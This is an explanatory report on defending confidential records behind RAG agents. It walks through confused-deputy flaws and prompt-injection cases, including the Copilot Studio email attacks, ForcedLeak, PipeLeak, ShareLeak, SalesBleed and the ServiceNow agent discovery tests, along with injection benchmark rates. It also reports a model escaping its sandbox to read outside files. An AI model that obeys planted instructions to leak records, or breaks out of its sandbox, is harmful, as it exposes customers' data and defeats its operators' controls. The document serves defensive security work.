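# Protecting confidential records behind an internal retrieval agent when the public-facing agent is compromised

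## The two-agent system and how its public side can be compromised

Many organisations now let customers and staff question their document archives in plain language. The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the archive for relevant passages and a large language model writes an answer from them. Where the archive is confidential, designers often divide the work between two agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose their next action, such as calling a tool or contacting another program. The public-facing agent, or router, receives messages from outside and passes requests to internal agents. The internal agent, or analyst, searches the confidential records and writes answers from them, and customers never connect to it.

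The split is useful for ordinary engineering reasons, since one public-facing router can serve several specialised agents and a team can rebuild the analyst without changing the website. It also puts the records one step further from the internet, which makes it look like a security measure. How much protection that step gives depends on what the analyst will do for a router that an attacker controls, and on which access rules still hold in that case.

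### One question, there and back

As an example, an invented insurer has 500 customers and keeps 20 private passages on each of them (policy terms, claim letters, medical reports, payment details), or 10,000 in total. Another 2,000 passages are internal claims notes, which the claims staff share and customers have no right to read. Each passage is a chunk, meaning the software stores and retrieves it as one unit, so the whole store holds 12,000 chunks.

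Before anyone submits a query, an encoder converts each chunk into a long list of numbers called an embedding. The encoder is a neural network trained to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings. A vector database stores the embeddings with their chunks. When a query arrives, the database finds the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the query's.

Suppose customer 217 logs in and asks whether the policy covers damage from a burst pipe. The router's model classifies the message as one that needs customer records and writes a request to the analyst. The analyst runs the question through the same encoder and sends the embedding to the vector database. The database compares it with the 12,000 stored embeddings and returns the five closest chunks. This step is called top-k retrieval, and the insurer has set k = 5. The analyst's model then receives the question, the five chunks and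 its standing instructions, and writes an answer, which the router passes to the customer.

Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on RAG systems, put the search into one formula and the writing into another. In slightly simplified notation:

R(q, D) = Top-k of σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)), for i = 1 to N

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

Here q is the question, D is the collection of N chunks, E is the encoder and σ is a similarity score. F is the model that writes the answer y, and P is its standing instructions. A common choice for σ is cosine similarity, the dot product of two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

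Ranking records by similarity can put another customer's record above the customer's own. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show this. In this example, the burst-pipe question has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). A clause in customer 217's own policy, at (0.28, 0.96), scores 0.80. A letter about a burst pipe in customer 340's file, at (0.6, 0.8), scores 0.96. A note about parking fines, at (−0.6, 0.8), scores 0. Customer 340's letter ranks first because it resembles the question more closely than the policy clause does.

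Neither formula depends on who is asking. If customer 217 should see only their own chunks, another component has to enforce that. One example is a retrieval filter, an authorization rule that code applies at search time to keep forbidden chunks from reaching the model.

### The credential and the confused deputy

The analyst also needs some reason to accept the router's requests. The simplest arrangement is a service credential, a secret that identifies the router itself and grants the same rights whoever is asking. Because the insurer's router serves all 500 customers and the claims staff, the developers give its credential the right to read everything in the store, which holds 500 × 20 private chunks plus 2,000 shared notes, or 12,000 items in total. Customer 217 is entitled to 20 of these, so a router working for that customer has rights to 600 times as many items as the customer does.

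Without a further check, whoever controls the router's requests can reach all 12,000 chunks. At five chunks per request, retrieving them all would take at least 2,400 requests, and more in practice because results overlap. A single request may be enough to retrieve one person's medical report.

The flaw is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there ran a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The billing file was in the same directory. When one user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and Tymshare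 lost its billing information.

Hardy considered having the compiler refuse to write to any file in the system directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. The compiler could instead refuse the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have to keep extending the list. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler "serves two masters". It held some authority from the user who ran it and some from its licence, and had no way to state which it was using for a given write. The term "confused deputy" still means a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on behalf of a person who lacks it.

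Tymshare's first fix was a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name, so a user with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to give.

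The insurer's router is in the same position as the compiler. It has the customer's authority, which covers 20 chunks, and its own, which covers 12,000. Like the file name at Tymshare, a customer number written into a request identifies what to access but doesn't prove the right to access it. Tran and colleagues list confused-deputy behaviour among the privacy attacks on RAG systems, and cite a demonstration in which Microsoft's Copilot for Microsoft 365 revealed content from a confidential document that had supposedly been deleted.

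The security company Quarkslab argues that the permission check belongs in the tool that the model calls. It separates the user, the application, the model, the tool and the backend that holds the data, and it treats the tool as the deputy. A developer could forbid the router to discuss other people's records in its system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model. This would make the model harder to mislead, but the tool would still run any request the model produced. The router is also more exposed than Hardy's compiler in one way. The compiler ran fixed code, and a user could influence it only through the file name. A language model takes its instructions from text, so almost any sentence it reads might redirect it.

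### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a model receives its developer's instructions, the user's message and any documents as text, and has to infer which parts to act on. The injection is direct if the attacker sends it to the agent, as a customer could by typing into the insurer's chat window. It is indirect if it is in content that the agent reads while working, such as an uploaded repair invoice.

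Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, gives an everyday example of an indirect attack. An attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. When the user asks an assistant to summarize the inbox, the assistant reads the email and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had requested it. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without having a particular victim in mind.

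NIST, the US standards institute, uses "agent hijacking" as another name for indirect prompt injection. Direct prompt injection matters at least as much for a public-facing router, since anyone can write to it, so "hijacked" below covers both kinds.

### Hijacked, seized and planted

An attacker may take over the router's model, take over the router's whole process, or leave the router alone and write into the data. Different defenses still work in each case.

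| Threat | What the attacker controls | What the defender can still rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked router | Whatever the router's model writes: which internal agent it contacts, the wording of the request, any field the model fills in | The router's code, credentials and network rules, all working as built |
| Seized router | The whole process: its code, its memory, every credential it holds and every message it sends | Whatever runs or lives elsewhere: the checks made by the analyst and the database, signing keys, outside firewalls, request counts and logs |
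| Planted instructions | The text of one or more stored chunks | A router that works normally, correct identities and credentials, and any record of who wrote each chunk |

When the router is hijacked, much depends on which component fills in each field of a request. Suppose customer 217 gets the router's model to request customer 340's file. If the model fills in the customer number, the attacker controls it. If ordinary code copies the number from the login session, it stays at 217 whatever the model writes. This helps only if a later component uses the number to restrict the search. A request can carry "217" in its identity field and a question about customer 340 in its text, and an unfiltered search uses only the text, so it can return customer 340's records.

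An attacker may seize the router through an ordinary intrusion, using a flaw in a software library or a stolen administrator's password, without involving the language model at all. The attacker can then put any number in the identity field. They can also copy the service credential and use it from any machine that the network rules allow, until someone revokes it. Evidence that the router could not have made up is still useful, such as a delegated token, which is a short-lived signed credential from a separate login service that states which customer a request is for. The attacker can misuse tokens that pass through the router but cannot use it to sign new ones.

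A hijack can become a seizure if the router's model can run code. Anthropic reports that during outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the enclosure meant to confine it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, and no attacker was steering the model. Still, a router that can run code on the machine where its credential is stored gives a hijacker a path to seizure. The risk is much lower if the router can only choose among a few fixed requests.

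Planted instructions are attack text in stored data that an internal agent later reads. At the insurer, an attacker who is also a customer could put them in the free-text description of a claim, which software stores as a chunk. Some weeks later, a claims handler who is authorized to read all 12,000 chunks asks the analyst about similar claims, and the attacker's chunk is among the five closest matches returned. The attack now targets the analyst's model. Every check on the caller correctly passes because the caller is a genuine employee.

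Attackers can also improve the odds that the search will pick their passage. Tran and colleagues describe PoisonedRAG, a method that builds each passage from two parts, one to match an expected question and the other to steer the answer. PoisonedRAG aims to produce a wrong answer, but an attacker who wants to steal records also needs the search to retrieve the planted passage. The thief then needs a way to get the data out, such as a tool that sends email, because the analyst's reply goes to the claims handler. The threats can also combine, since a hijacked router with permission to file claims notes can plant the passage itself.

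### How often current models yield

If a router's model never followed injected instructions, designers could concentrate on seizure. Some models come close. Anthropic reports results from a benchmark of indirect attacks that the security company Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (a part of NIST) and model developers. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks from public competitions, favouring those that worked on several models, and set them in 37 scenarios. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most of the rest. The success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.0% in tool use, the part of the benchmark closest to a router's work. Most of its failures came in tasks where the model operates a graphical screen.

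A stronger attacker succeeds much more often. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each of those same scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, 56.87% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Adding probes that inspect incoming content for injected instructions cut the success rate to 12.80%, but at least one attempt still succeeded in 36 scenarios. Anthropic fairly calls the test highly permissive, since real attackers usually can't train against the deployment they are targeting, and 200 attempts might well set off an alarm. The test also used a coding agent rather than a router.

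All of the successful injections occurred when a safety classifier had diverted the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests and followed none of the injections. A company that chooses a router's model by its published score may have another model answering some of the traffic.

Later results show that models differ widely in how well they resist attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported in December 2026 on a public comparison by Gray Swan. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, and Anthropic's models were close behind. For Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, the figure was 94.3%. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1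 Pro, another open-weight model. Open-weight models matter here because organisations with confidential records have an obvious reason to prefer a model they can run on their own machines.

Broader surveys find higher average attack success rates than the best laboratories' figures. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering old and new models, found that 19.6% of indirect attack runs succeeded as judged by a language model, and 15.4% by a rule-based check. For direct attacks, SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports success rates from 7.89% to 88.30% when attackers persisted over a whole conversation with 15 closed models that had no added safeguards. The rate for GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% on single messages to 24.7% over conversations. Those models date from earlier in 2026 or before, and the tests included requests for things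 like hate speech, so the percentages do not measure how often attackers would steal records. Persistence would probably still help them, since a chat window makes it easy to keep trying.

It is also unclear whether better models alone will close the gap, because attackers use them too. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested attacks written by groups of cooperating AI agents and found that every target model became markedly less resistant as the attacking models became more capable. The strongest attackers succeeded against even the most robust targets.

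The low rates are less reassuring for the insurer than they look, because an attacker can try again. In the first Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Fable 5.1 and its fallback models together succeeded in 5 of 7,124 runs, about one in 1,400. If every attempt had that same independent chance, 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. This is only an illustration, since real attempts are not independent and can be noticed, but if the router has a service credential for the whole store, one success puts 12,000 chunks in reach. Over 15 attempts, switching from a model with a 9.2% attack success rate to one with a 1.0% rate makes a break-in roughly nine times less likely. Limiting the router's rights in each session to one customer's records makes the exposure 600 times smaller, however often the attacker tries. If customer 217 hijacked such a router, they would get only the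 20 chunks they could already read.

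## Public inputs connected directly to customer records: Copilot Studio and Agentforce

The insurer's router has to request records from another agent, but in many commercial deployments a single agent both reads messages from the public and has the tool that searches the customer database. During 2025 and 2026, security researchers showed that agents of this kind on two widely used platforms would send out customer records on a stranger's instructions. The platforms are Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents without writing code, and Agentforce, from Salesforce, which is best known for customer relationship management (CRM) software. A company's CRM database holds its records of customers, sales leads and deals.

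The thefts were possible because the agent read untrusted input, could reach the records, and had a channel that carried data to the attacker. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and argues that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three conditions. Willison thinks a filter that stops 99% of attacks isn't enough, because an attacker will look for the other 1%. The channel to the attacker, according to Willison, is generally the easiest condition to remove. Salesforce's experience is a fair test of that advice because the company has now closed three such channels, one after another.

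### An agent that any email could trigger

In late October 2024, Microsoft published a video of a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. Customers emailed requests to a shared inbox. Without human help, the agent looked up each customer's earlier engagements, chose a suitable consultant and emailed that person the request with its background. *AgentFlayer*, a two-part report from Zenity Labs, a security company's research group, describes how the researchers built and attacked a smaller copy of this agent.

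In the copy, any email to the inbox started the agent, whoever sent it. The agent had a knowledge file listing which representative handled each account, a tool that fetched records from a Salesforce CRM, and a tool that sent email.

The researchers' first email got the agent to reply with the names of its knowledge sources. A second got it to list its tools, including an internal Copilot Studio search tool that the researchers had not added. These names let them write more precise instructions. A third email made the agent send back the contents of the knowledge file, and a fourth made it query the CRM and email the customer records to the attacker's address. Nobody on the receiving side had to click or approve anything.

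The knowledge file in the copy held only about 10 rows, but Zenity Labs estimates that the agent could leak about 100 rows at a time. From the CRM, the agent sent dozens of records, as many as would fit in one email. The report describes this as taking the entire CRM, which is fair for a small test database, but a larger one would take repeated emails. At 100 rows per email, a table of 12,000 rows would take 120 emails, which an attacker could automate because each email started a new run of the agent.

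The researchers attacked a copy of McKinsey's agent, not the real one, which may have had safeguards the copy lacked. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) describes many security researchers' reports as overhyped but calls this one sobering. The design is not rare. SecurityWeek reports that researchers found over 3,000 Copilot Studio agents that engage with the internet, though that figure doesn't show how many of them can read customer records.

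Zenity reported the flaw to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on 13 March, rated the flaw critical, issued a fix on 24 April and paid Zenity $8,000. Microsoft didn't explain the fix, but Zenity's tests suggested that it was mainly a classifier, a model that detects injected instructions and blocks them before the agent reads them. The fix stopped Zenity's original emails from working. The agent could still read mail from strangers, query the CRM and send mail to any address, so all three conditions remained and only the first had become harder to exploit. Zenity expects reworded attacks to get through, which seems right because Gray Swan's automated attacker got past Anthropic's similar probes in most scenarios.

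Restricting who could trigger the agent or whom it could email would have been more dependable. Zenity recommends naming the exact addresses that may trigger it, which is awkward for an inbox meant to receive mail from new customers. Restricting the recipients would have had almost no drawback, because the agent only needed to email the company's own staff. If ordinary code had chosen the recipient from the staff list, instead of letting the model fill in an address, the fourth email would have delivered the batch of customer records to a company representative.

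### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a company's website and saves each visitor's entries as a lead, the record of a possible customer. On 28 July 2025, the security company Noma reported to Salesforce that an attacker could use such a form to plant instructions for an Agentforce agent. According to Noma's *ForcedLeak* (2025), the researchers put the instructions in the form's description field because it accepts 42,000 characters, while the name, company and email fields allow only 40 or 80.

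The attack had no effect until an employee used the agent. In Noma's test, the employee asked it to check the new lead, answer the lead's questions and draft an email with the results. The agent read the lead's description, followed the instructions in it as well as the employee's, and searched the CRM for other leads' email addresses. The employee's wording made the attack easier because it told the agent to act on what the lead had written. Noma gives no success rate, so it is hard to tell how often a more cautious request, such as one for a summary, would have led to the same theft.

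The planted instructions made the agent end its answer with an image whose web address contained the stolen details. When the employee's browser requested the image to display it, the request sent those details to whoever ran the server at that address. To prevent this kind of leak, Salesforce used a content security policy, a list that tells the browser which domains a page may load images from. But one domain on the list had expired, and Noma bought it for $5.

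ForcedLeak has a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual scale for software flaws, up from an initial 9.1, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Salesforce acknowledged the report on 31 July and later regained control of the domain. On 8 September, it also began enforcing Trusted URLs, an allowlist of web addresses to which agents may send output (Martin, 2025, *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*). Noma publicly disclosed the flaw on 25 September.

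Both measures acted on outgoing data. In an alert that The Hacker News quotes, Salesforce described the allowlist as protection against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection", so the company was not claiming that it prevented injection. Visitors could still write text that an agent would read, and a request about one lead could still cause a search of all leads.

Noma also blamed the agent's loose boundaries, because it answered a question about mixing colours that had nothing to do with sales. This looks like a minor fault by comparison, since an agent that answers off-topic questions but can open only the lead under review can leak little data.

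### PipeLeak and ShareLeak

An Agentforce agent could also send email, so Noma's statement that the theft would have been impossible without a way around the image restriction was true only of theft through images. On 15 April 2026 another security company, Capsule Security, published an attack it named PipeLeak, in which the attacker again put instructions in a web form and the agent emailed the records out. Trusted URLs had no effect because it restricted web addresses, not email recipients.

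In the demonstration that CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes, an employee asked the agent to review a lead, and the agent followed the planted instructions, retrieved lead records with its ordinary lookup function and emailed them to the attacker. A single form submission exposed many leads because the lookup function was not limited to the one under review. The employee saw no sign that data had left. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, said in VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) that the tests never reached a limit and that the agent "would just continue to leak all the CRM". His claim goes further than the CSO Online demonstration, which took multiple lead records in bulk, but neither article mentions a cap that would have stopped the agent from taking more.

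Salesforce accepted that the injection worked but disputed how much of the problem was its responsibility. It called the exfiltration route "configuration-specific", pointing to an optional setting that requires a person to approve the agent's actions. Capsule answered that the default was insecure, and Paz argued that an agent whose every operation needs approval is "not really an agent". Capsule has a commercial interest in the dispute because its product checks agents' actions as they run. The company's launch, covered in Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026), coincided with the disclosure.

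Capsule had the better argument about the default setting, though, and Salesforce soon acted on it. Claw Times reports that a Salesforce spokesperson said the company had fixed the specific scenario and now required human confirmation by default before an agent sends email. Paz's objection is weaker against this narrower rule, since an agent can do a lot of work without sending email. At the time of disclosure, Salesforce had not issued a public advisory for PipeLeak or a CVE, the identifier that public catalogues use to list a flaw, so PipeLeak had no score to compare with ForcedLeak's 9.4.

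Confirmation may protect less than it appears to. In Noma's scenario, the employee had asked for an email to a lead who was the attacker, so a confirmation box would show the address the employee expected. Only someone who read the body closely would notice other people's details in it. An allowlist of recipients would have the same weakness, because a sales agent has to answer new leads, and the attacker becomes an approved recipient by filling in the form.

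Capsule disclosed a similar flaw in Copilot Studio, called ShareLeak, on the same day. The agent processed forms from SharePoint, Microsoft's service for sharing documents and lists. Text disguised as a system message in a public comment field caused the agent to look up customer data in connected lists and email it out through Outlook. Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025, seven months after Microsoft's fix for the Zenity emails. Microsoft confirmed the flaw, which has a severity score of 7.5, on 5 December and patched it on 15 January 2026.

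VentureBeat adds that Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious during Capsule's test, but nothing stopped the agent from sending the data out. Software that monitors for sensitive data leaving the company did not react, because the agent was authorised to send mail through Outlook.

### Closing one way out at a time

Zenity found another attack on Agentforce in 2026, SalesBleed, which it reported to Salesforce in June and published on 24 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* explains that the attack started from the same web form as ForcedLeak and PipeLeak. The agent collected company names and deal sizes, and the data got past Trusted URLs through DNS, the system that translates domain names into numerical addresses. Looking up a name normally sends it to a server that the domain's owner controls, so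 the name can carry data even if nobody loads a page. Salesforce fully closed the gap on 18 August.

An approved address can also pass data on to an unapproved one. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* describes an attack in which a victim clicked a malicious link and Copilot searched the victim's own mail and files. The content security policy would have blocked a direct request to the attacker's server, but it allowed requests to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and a flaw in Bing let outsiders make it send requests elsewhere. This made Bing a confused deputy, like the compiler at Tymshare.

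The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports that Zenity distinguishes soft limits, such as filters and instructions to the model, from hard limits, such as blocked image addresses. Hard limits are the better use of effort because rewording an email may defeat a classifier, whereas defeating an address list takes an expired domain or a flaw in an approved service. But each hard limit covers only one channel, and Salesforce added new fixes after attackers moved from one channel to another.

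| Case | Where the attacker's text came in | How the data left | Fix | Condition the fix acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio demonstration, fixed April 2025 | Email to an open inbox | Email from the agent | Apparently a classifier for injected instructions | Untrusted input, in part |
| ForcedLeak, fixed September 2025 | Public web form | Image address on an expired domain | Domain recovered, allowlist for web addresses | Way out, for web addresses |
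| ShareLeak, fixed January 2026 | Public SharePoint form | Email through Outlook | Patch inside Microsoft's service | Unclear |
| PipeLeak, fix reported April 2026 | Public web form | Email from the agent | Human confirmation by default | Way out, for email |
| SalesBleed, fixed August 2026 | Public web form | DNS lookup | Gap in the address control closed | Way out, for DNS lookups |

None of the fixes whose workings are known reduced the number of records the agent could reach. This is understandable, because Microsoft and Salesforce can quickly change their own filters and address lists, but only the customer knows which records a given agent needs.

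An agent that talks to customers can also leak data through its chat replies, which no address list can block. In December 2025, the security company Tenable tested a Copilot Studio travel-booking agent, and it disclosed other customers' records in its chat reply. The attacker was the person in the conversation, and a customer-service agent has to be able to answer that person. The agent also let the researchers change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0, so broad access to records can cost a company money even when no data leaves.

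### What a second agent would have changed

If McKinsey's design used two agents, with a router reading the inbox and an analyst holding the CRM tool, an attacker's email could hijack the router just as it hijacked Zenity's copy. The router would then ask the analyst for customer records. If the analyst accepted the router's service credential as sufficient authorization, it would fetch the records and the router would email them out. The theft would take one more internal message than it would with a single agent. The attacker might find it harder to discover the tools, since the router would not hold the CRM tool, but could probably learn about them by asking a few exploratory questions.

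The split would help if the analyst gave the router less customer data than the CRM tool gave the single agent. To forward a request, the router needs to know who handles the sender's account and perhaps the sender's last request. An analyst that accepted one account number and returned only those two items could not return dozens of full records in a single reply.

Even so, the attacker could keep changing the account number. At the insurer, limiting each request to one customer would reduce the chunks it can reach from 12,000 to 20 and block access to the shared claims notes. But if the router's model fills in the customer number, the attacker can still work through all 500 customers. At five chunks per request, fetching their 10,000 private chunks takes at least 2,000 requests, or four per customer, with or without the rule. To protect the other 499 customers, the analyst needs evidence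 of who is asking, and the router's model must not be able to write that evidence.

Splitting the agent would have done less against the form attacks, because they need not involve the public-facing agent. A visitor's text reaches the internal agent through the database when an authorized employee asks about it, like the planted claim description at the insurer. The risk then depends on whether the internal agent can itself send data outside the organization. PipeLeak's method would fail if that agent had no email tool and could only return text to staff. ForcedLeak's method might still work, because the employee's browser made the request for the image, so the staff interface would also have to show answers without loading anything from the web.

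Agentforce may already have had a division of this sort. In its account of SalesBleed, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, Zenity says a "subagent" had the record-search tool. The planted instructions requested only company names and deal sizes, but Zenity says they could have requested anything the tool could reach, which in a typical deployment includes accounts and contacts.

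## A help-desk assistant that could reach privileged agents: ServiceNow

Research on ServiceNow shows in more detail how one commercial agent can pass an attacker's request to a more powerful one. Large companies use ServiceNow's software to run their help desks. Employees file tickets describing a problem, and support staff work through them. Now Assist, ServiceNow's generative AI product, includes agents that read, sort and update these tickets.

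In 2025 Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, found two ways to misuse the agents. In the first, an agent working for a genuine administrator followed someone else's instructions. In the second, the platform accepted an outsider's false claim to be an administrator. AppOmni benefits from alarming findings because it sells a product that monitors ServiceNow agents, but ServiceNow confirmed the first behaviour and patched the second.

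### How the agents found each other

Now Assist agents can hand work to each other even if nobody has placed them in the same workflow. According to AppOmni, two background components make this possible. One manages a task and delegates parts of it. The other, called the Orchestrator, searches for the most suitable agent when a part needs one.

Three settings determine which agents the Orchestrator can find. The language model has to support discovery, and both models available to customers did. The agents have to belong to the same team, and the platform automatically put all agents deployed to the same chat channel on one team. Each agent also has to be marked as discoverable, which the platform did by default on publication. An administrator who published a harmless ticket reader and a powerful record editor to the same channel had therefore connected them, perhaps without knowing it.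 According to AppOmni, most administrators don't realise the two background components exist.

ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* lists a setting that lets customers turn off discovery in Virtual Agent, the company's chatbot, but the chatbot then answers questions without using any agents. ServiceNow is more cautious about agents from other companies. Its *Data Discovery policy and job manager AI agent*, the documentation for one of the agents it supplies, lists use by third-party agents as off by default.

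### The two-ticket test

Costello published two of ServiceNow's own agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. One agent could read and summarise incident tickets. The other, the Record Management agent, could read, create and update many kinds of record, including tickets. He then created an ordinary user who could file tickets but not open anyone else's.

As that user, Costello filed a ticket whose description field contained instructions for any agent that read it to copy the text of an earlier ticket, with help from other agents if necessary. When the administrator asked the first agent to work on the new ticket, it followed the planted instructions and brought in the Record Management agent. That agent read the earlier ticket and copied its description into the new one. The ordinary user could then read the confidential text in their own ticket. ServiceNow's protection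 against prompt injection was on throughout.

In other tests, the agents gave a malicious user the administrator role. On an installation that could send email, they also sent the contents of records to an outside address. AppOmni reports no success rates, so the tests show that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

In the two-ticket test, the agent wrote the confidential text into a record that the attacker already had permission to read, and the text never left the company's own system. The test used none of the outgoing channels that Microsoft and Salesforce have tried to close, so an allowlist of web addresses or email recipients would not have stopped it. In Willison's terms, the channel to the attacker includes every place where the agent can write and the attacker can read. At the insurer, an agent that can add notes to a claim would create such a channel if customers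 can see the notes on their own claims.

### Why the user's own rights did not help

By default, a Now Assist agent runs with the rights of whoever started the session. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* calls this the "dynamic user" setting. The alternative is an "AI user", a separate account whose roles stay the same no matter who is asking, much like the insurer's service credential.

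The dynamic user is much safer for questions from the public. If the insurer adopted it, the analyst could search only customer 217's 20 chunks when that customer asked a question. But when a claims handler asks about customer 217's claim, the analyst runs with the handler's rights, and any instructions planted in the claim can direct it to search all 12,000 chunks.

The permission checks between agents don't catch this. When a user calls an agent, the platform checks that the user may do so and then runs the agent under its configured identity. It uses that identity for the check on the next agent in the chain. In Costello's test, every agent in the chain ran under the administrator's identity, so every check passed. The platform never checked the permissions of the ticket's author, who had supplied the request.

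ServiceNow lets builders give an agent fewer rights than its user through role filtering, which limits the agent to the user's roles that its builder has approved. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, updated in September 2026, recommends role filtering for agents that highly privileged users may call but that should not have high privileges themselves. Victor Chen of ServiceNow explains that a limit on a workflow also applies to the agents and tools the workflow calls. ServiceNow's developer reference requires builders to list the roles an agent may inherit for any agent that runs as its caller.

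AppOmni did not report testing role filtering. A filter that removed the right to edit tickets would probably have stopped the two-ticket test, because the agents could not have copied the text to where its author could see it. Restricting what an agent can read is harder, since a role usually covers a whole type of record. An agent that helps claims handlers compare claims needs a role that can read claims, and at the insurer this role would still give the agent access to every customer's file.

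ServiceNow has also tightened the rules on who may call an agent. On new installations, the platform will not run an agent until someone has written an access rule for it. Companies that upgrade an existing installation have to opt in. This is a sensible default, but it would not have affected Costello's test, because the administrator was allowed to call both agents.

### ServiceNow's reply

ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were working as intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risk. Costello found the discovery alarming because it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options" (The Hacker News, 2025).

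In February 2026, AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reported that ServiceNow had also emailed customers about the risk and credited AppOmni. Discovery was still on by default. Costello said it should be off until a customer chooses to use it.

ServiceNow's defaults connected agents without anyone deciding to connect them, and a company can only accept a risk it knows about. There is a reasonable case for the design, because specialised agents that cooperate can do jobs that none of them could do alone, and customers buy the product partly for this. Every component in the test also followed its rules. If discovery were optional, customers who want it could still turn it on in the settings. Salesforce made a comparable change to its defaults after PipeLeak.

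The AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted catalogue, lists AppOmni's finding as risk research, not an incident. This is fair, since neither AppOmni nor ServiceNow has described a real theft by this method. The index also found no published third-party testing of ServiceNow's agents, so outside evidence about them comes mainly from researchers like Costello.

### Separate teams and human approval

AppOmni recommends dividing agents into teams, each with only the agents a task needs. Because the Orchestrator searches only within a team, a ticket reader on a separate team could not find the record editor, whatever instructions it had read. This is a hard limit in Zenity's sense, since ordinary code decides which agents are available. Companies can set up teams themselves instead of accepting the automatic grouping, and ServiceNow's *Building AI Agents Guide* shows developers how to name each member.

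Grouping agents by task limits what actions an attacker can trigger but does little to limit which records the attacker can reach. If the insurer put its analyst on a team by itself, planted instructions could not make it call an agent that sends email or edits claims. The analyst could still search all 12,000 chunks on a claims handler's behalf and give the handler a false answer. AppOmni notes more generally that a successful attack can still use everything the team's own agents can do.

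Some tasks need both reading and writing. An agent that sorts tickets has to read what strangers have written and then record a category. Putting a general record editor on its team would recreate the original problem. A safer tool would only let the agent assign one of, say, 12 fixed categories to the ticket under review. Planted instructions could still put that ticket in the wrong category, but the agent couldn't use the tool to copy text from another ticket or reclassify other people's tickets.

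AppOmni's other main recommendation is to require human approval for powerful tools. ServiceNow calls this supervised mode, in which a tool waits for a person to approve each action. In the two-ticket test, the administrator would have seen a request to edit a ticket after asking only for help sorting it. Many administrators would have noticed the mismatch, particularly if the request showed the text about to be copied.

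They would be less likely to notice on a busy day. If a claims handler deals with 40 claims and each requires three changes to records, supervised mode would require 120 approvals, nearly all of them routine. Costello told AdExchanger that a human in the loop is the only real fix, and acknowledged that it undercuts the automation customers are paying for. He slightly overstates the conflict, because narrower tools and separate teams reduce the number of actions that need approval. The insurer could let its agents set a claim's category freely and require approval only for sending email or copying text between files.

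A single setting can also undo supervised mode. ServiceNow's settings reference lists a property that makes agents run without approval even when their tools require it. The property is off by default, and AppOmni advises companies to check that it is still off.

Monitoring is a weaker safeguard here because the attack involves so few actions. ServiceNow's reference describes a kill switch for runaway agents. By default it only issues a warning, and only after five runs on each of 25 records within an observation window, or 125 runs in total. The two-ticket test took one run. A tool that examines what agents are doing might be more likely to catch the attack. TechTarget's *ServiceNow reintroduces itself as an AI 'security company'* describes an April 2026 demonstration in which ServiceNow's software reported a prompt injection and disabled the affected agent. ServiceNow planned to ship the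 feature in August. It would still have to recognise the injection, which the protection in Costello's test failed to do.

### BodySnatcher

Costello's second finding, which he named BodySnatcher, let an outsider with no ServiceNow account act as any user whose email address they knew. AppOmni calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability so far. ForcedLeak has a slightly higher severity score, 9.4 against 9.3, but BodySnatcher was easier to exploit in that it did not require an employee to open a ticket or ask an agent a question.

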